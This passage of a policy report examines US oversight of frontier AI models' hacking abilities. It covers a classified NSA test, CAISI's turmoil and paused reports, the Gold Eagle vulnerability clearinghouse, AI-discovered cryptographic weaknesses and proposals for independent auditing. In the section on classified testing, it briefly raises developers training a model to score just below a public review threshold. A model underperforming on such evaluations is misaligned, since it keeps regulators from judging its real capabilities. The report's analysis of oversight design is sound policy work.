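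The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps: major developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short. The test also does not measure resistance to attack, so a model that scores low on hacking ability could go unreviewed and still be easy to hijack.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June partly fills that gap by directing the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service expects that this work could include joint testing and research.

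A White House official said the framework was finished by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published it. A month later the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners, so at least those criteria probably remained secret. The public therefore knows what the order asked for but not what the agencies and companies agreed to.

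### CAISI's year

CAISI went through two directors in four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days. In an August letter published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

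Chris Fall took over and left in July. Khanna's letter first describes his departure as a resignation, as the Associated Press did, but later cites reports that the White House had ousted both men. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. The report, which Gizmodo summarises, also described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

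Two members of Congress from different parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. Both of the letter's examples of useful CAISI reports were about the Chinese company DeepSeek.

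Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. He asked why CAISI had lost its leaders, why officials had blocked its reports, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He wanted answers by 1 September.

After the centre became CAISSI in the autumn, the White House became more involved in dealing with AI companies. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work with them. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) names its four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

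On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials and doesn't name the office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. More money would help, since its budget is $10 million a year, but a tester that depends on the White House for its influence will find it harder to publish findings the White House dislikes.

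### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI didn't stop publishing at once. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from a Chinese company, is dated 8 July, a month after the reported instruction. The assessment found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July.

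Both reports are about Chinese models, so the instruction may have covered only American ones, or officials may have made exceptions. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which overstates what happened in July but may well be accurate for the autumn.

Publishing evaluations lets outsiders check whether government laboratories agree. The GLM-5.2 report's estimate of how far the model lagged on hacking tasks, for example, was similar to that of UK AISI, another government laboratory. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for a classified NSA score.

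### Gold Eagle

The executive order also created a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software, which AI now finds faster than people can fix. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury hosts it with support from CISA and the Pentagon, and open-source groups take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse brings companies and agencies together to handle the flaws that AI models find, but it doesn't test the models themselves.

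CISA held a smaller gathering in June 2024, bringing more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They spent four hours working through a hypothetical security incident involving an AI system. A second exercise that September involved a hypothetical incident in financial services. CISA used the lessons in a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. The exercises let people practise whom to call and what to tell them, while Gold Eagle has to handle large numbers of real flaws.

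Anyone with a flaw to report, such as an AI company or a bank, can voluntarily submit it to Gold Eagle, whose software checks whether the report is valid and removes duplicates. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, an existing system for coordinated disclosure, meaning that the finder and the software's maker keep a flaw private while they work on a fix. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes these steps. Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, then handle the more important cases. Software companies write the patches and operators of critical infrastructure install them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

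CISA's reporting route changed soon afterwards. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* (2026), CISA planned to launch a new platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November. People could still use the old portal to reach CERT/CC.

Security specialists disagreed about how much of this work the government needed to do. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, security chief at the software security firm Corridor, thought private companies were already doing the job well and that CISA should regain its staff and its old role. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought that checking reports before they reached overworked volunteers would have "real value" if the government did it well. But she doubted the clearinghouse could prevent duplicate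 scans, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like.

Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, expected most people to report flaws directly to the software's maker and use the clearinghouse only when a flaw needed national coordination. His company runs Athena, one of several industry projects doing similar work, so he has a stake in where people report flaws. IBM and Red Hat have a similar project, as does the Linux Foundation. His prediction is still plausible, because a maker can fix its own product without the Treasury's help, while a flaw shared by hundreds of products may need someone to warn all their makers.

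Funding is a more immediate problem. The Treasury made no specific request for clearinghouse funding for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC didn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and that without more money reports could wait for weeks or months. A database of unfixed flaws would also be a very attractive target for hackers.

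Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate to report flaws. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. When Gold Eagle began, the main legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on 30 September (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, wanted stronger protections for companies that report their own problems. He said firms may be especially reluctant to report a flaw that has no fix yet (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

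It is too early to call Gold Eagle a success or a failure. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports of flaws, but gave no count. It also didn't name the companies involved, though Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic has said it would take part. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, who manages software flaws at CISA, said the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline early, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

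This work could still produce a shared standard. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Gazlay wants proof that an attacker can use a flaw before he tells anyone to fix it, and that he thinks defenders can safely ignore most flaws. If Gold Eagle published what proof it requires before opening a case, the industry projects could ask for the same proof, and a researcher would have to prepare only one report.

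### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the announcement, and they didn't name the algorithms or describe their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. Both companies still brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

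The US government had begun to act before the announcement. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

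The argument for secrecy is very strong here. The HAWK attack showed that a capable model needs little expert help, so naming a weak algorithm might be enough for someone else with such a model to find the weakness. Secrecy gives banks and governments time to replace the algorithm first.

That time is probably limited, because two companies working separately both found weaknesses and other developers will soon have equally good models. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, on the grounds that no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

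Secrecy also leaves organisations with little basis for deciding what to replace first. Outsiders can't check the December findings as they could the HAWK attack. They have to rely on two companies and on agencies that include the NSA, whose part in Dual_EC_DRBG is the main reason cryptographers distrust secret advice. The British confirmation helps, but it came from a close intelligence partner. Organisations don't need the details to follow the practical advice to adopt the post-quantum standards sooner, which independent cryptographers had already recommended.

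### Is classified testing justified?

A government has good reasons to hide parts of a hacking test. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, accepts that a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If the test used real, unfixed flaws, publishing it would reveal them to criminals. Developers could also train models on published questions, and if the threshold were public, they might train a model to score just below it.

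None of this requires total secrecy. NIST concealed the test data in its face recognition tests and in TrojAI, but published the rules and the scores. UK AISI publishes the hacking results of named American models, along with the number of attempts, the cost and the faults in its tests. The NSA could do something similar without revealing its test questions.

If the method is secret, outsiders cannot find errors in it. Such errors are common, as the misread answers and faulty puzzles in the international exercises showed. NSA testers are presumably skilled, but they can make these mistakes too. An error could send a harmless model through an unnecessary review or let a dangerous model avoid a necessary one.

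Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Smaller companies and academics can't learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Congress still has some oversight because it can ask for classified briefings, but a senator is unlikely to notice in a briefing that a scoring program picked out the wrong answer.

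Choosing trusted partners raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy. Early access to a powerful model can help a company repair its systems before its competitors do, and may also help its business. The order gives no criteria for the choice, so a company left out can't tell whether officials doubted its security, preferred a rival or never considered it.

Secrecy also makes test results harder for other governments to trust. Hickok doubts that many of them would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. They might accept the agency's warning that a model is dangerous, since a warning is easy to act on. Accepting its assurance that a model is safe requires much more trust, and a country that can't see the test has little reason to give it.

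There is therefore a convincing case for keeping the test questions, the unfixed flaws and perhaps the exact threshold secret, but a weak case for withholding the number of models assessed, the time allowed, the error rates the NSA has measured and the rules for choosing partners.

### Proposals for independent assessment

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes keeping the test classified but having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These centres are private non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MITRE's national security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend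 on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Using the centres as assessors would probably catch technical mistakes, which is the most urgent need. It would do less to make the assessments independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and sponsors several of the centres. The same few organisations already do much of this work. The Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and MITRE supplied most of the people who wrote NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile. Adding an assessor would also take time from a review that lasts at most 30 days. The government could save time by having the centres check the test in advance and then only a sample of the results.

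Under the same proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital, for example, might qualify because it runs an essential service and can keep a model secure. This is the easiest of the proposals to defend, because publishing the criteria would show companies how to qualify without revealing how the government measures hacking ability.

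The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, unrelated to Gold Eagle, for AI auditing in general. It would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees from companies that opted in. An assigned auditor would have less reason to please the company than one the company had chosen.

The need for such a body grew at the end of September, when leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. They promised to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as intended, Hindustan Times reported, but the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. An accrediting body could at least define "independent". Defining a competent audit would be harder, because accreditation needs minimum standards and there is no agreed method yet for testing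 resistance to attack. Opt-in funding is another weakness, since the companies with the most to hide could decline to join.

Three proposals in Congress would go beyond voluntary arrangements. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

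- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the new regulator would have no fixed federal pass mark to enforce.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That is the kind of preclearance that Executive Order 14409 declines to authorise.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch a model develop over months instead of meeting it a few days before release, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

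All three would give the Commerce Department much more power than CAISI has now. A regulator with legal powers wouldn't have to accept whichever version of a model a company offered, or a four-day limit on testing it. But putting the regulator in a civilian department wouldn't guarantee that its results were published. CAISI is already in the Commerce Department, and White House officials were reportedly able to pause its reports without changing any law. A bill meant to restore public testing would need to require publication, with narrow exceptions for details that would help an attacker, and protect the head of the new body from being dismissed over an unwelcome finding.
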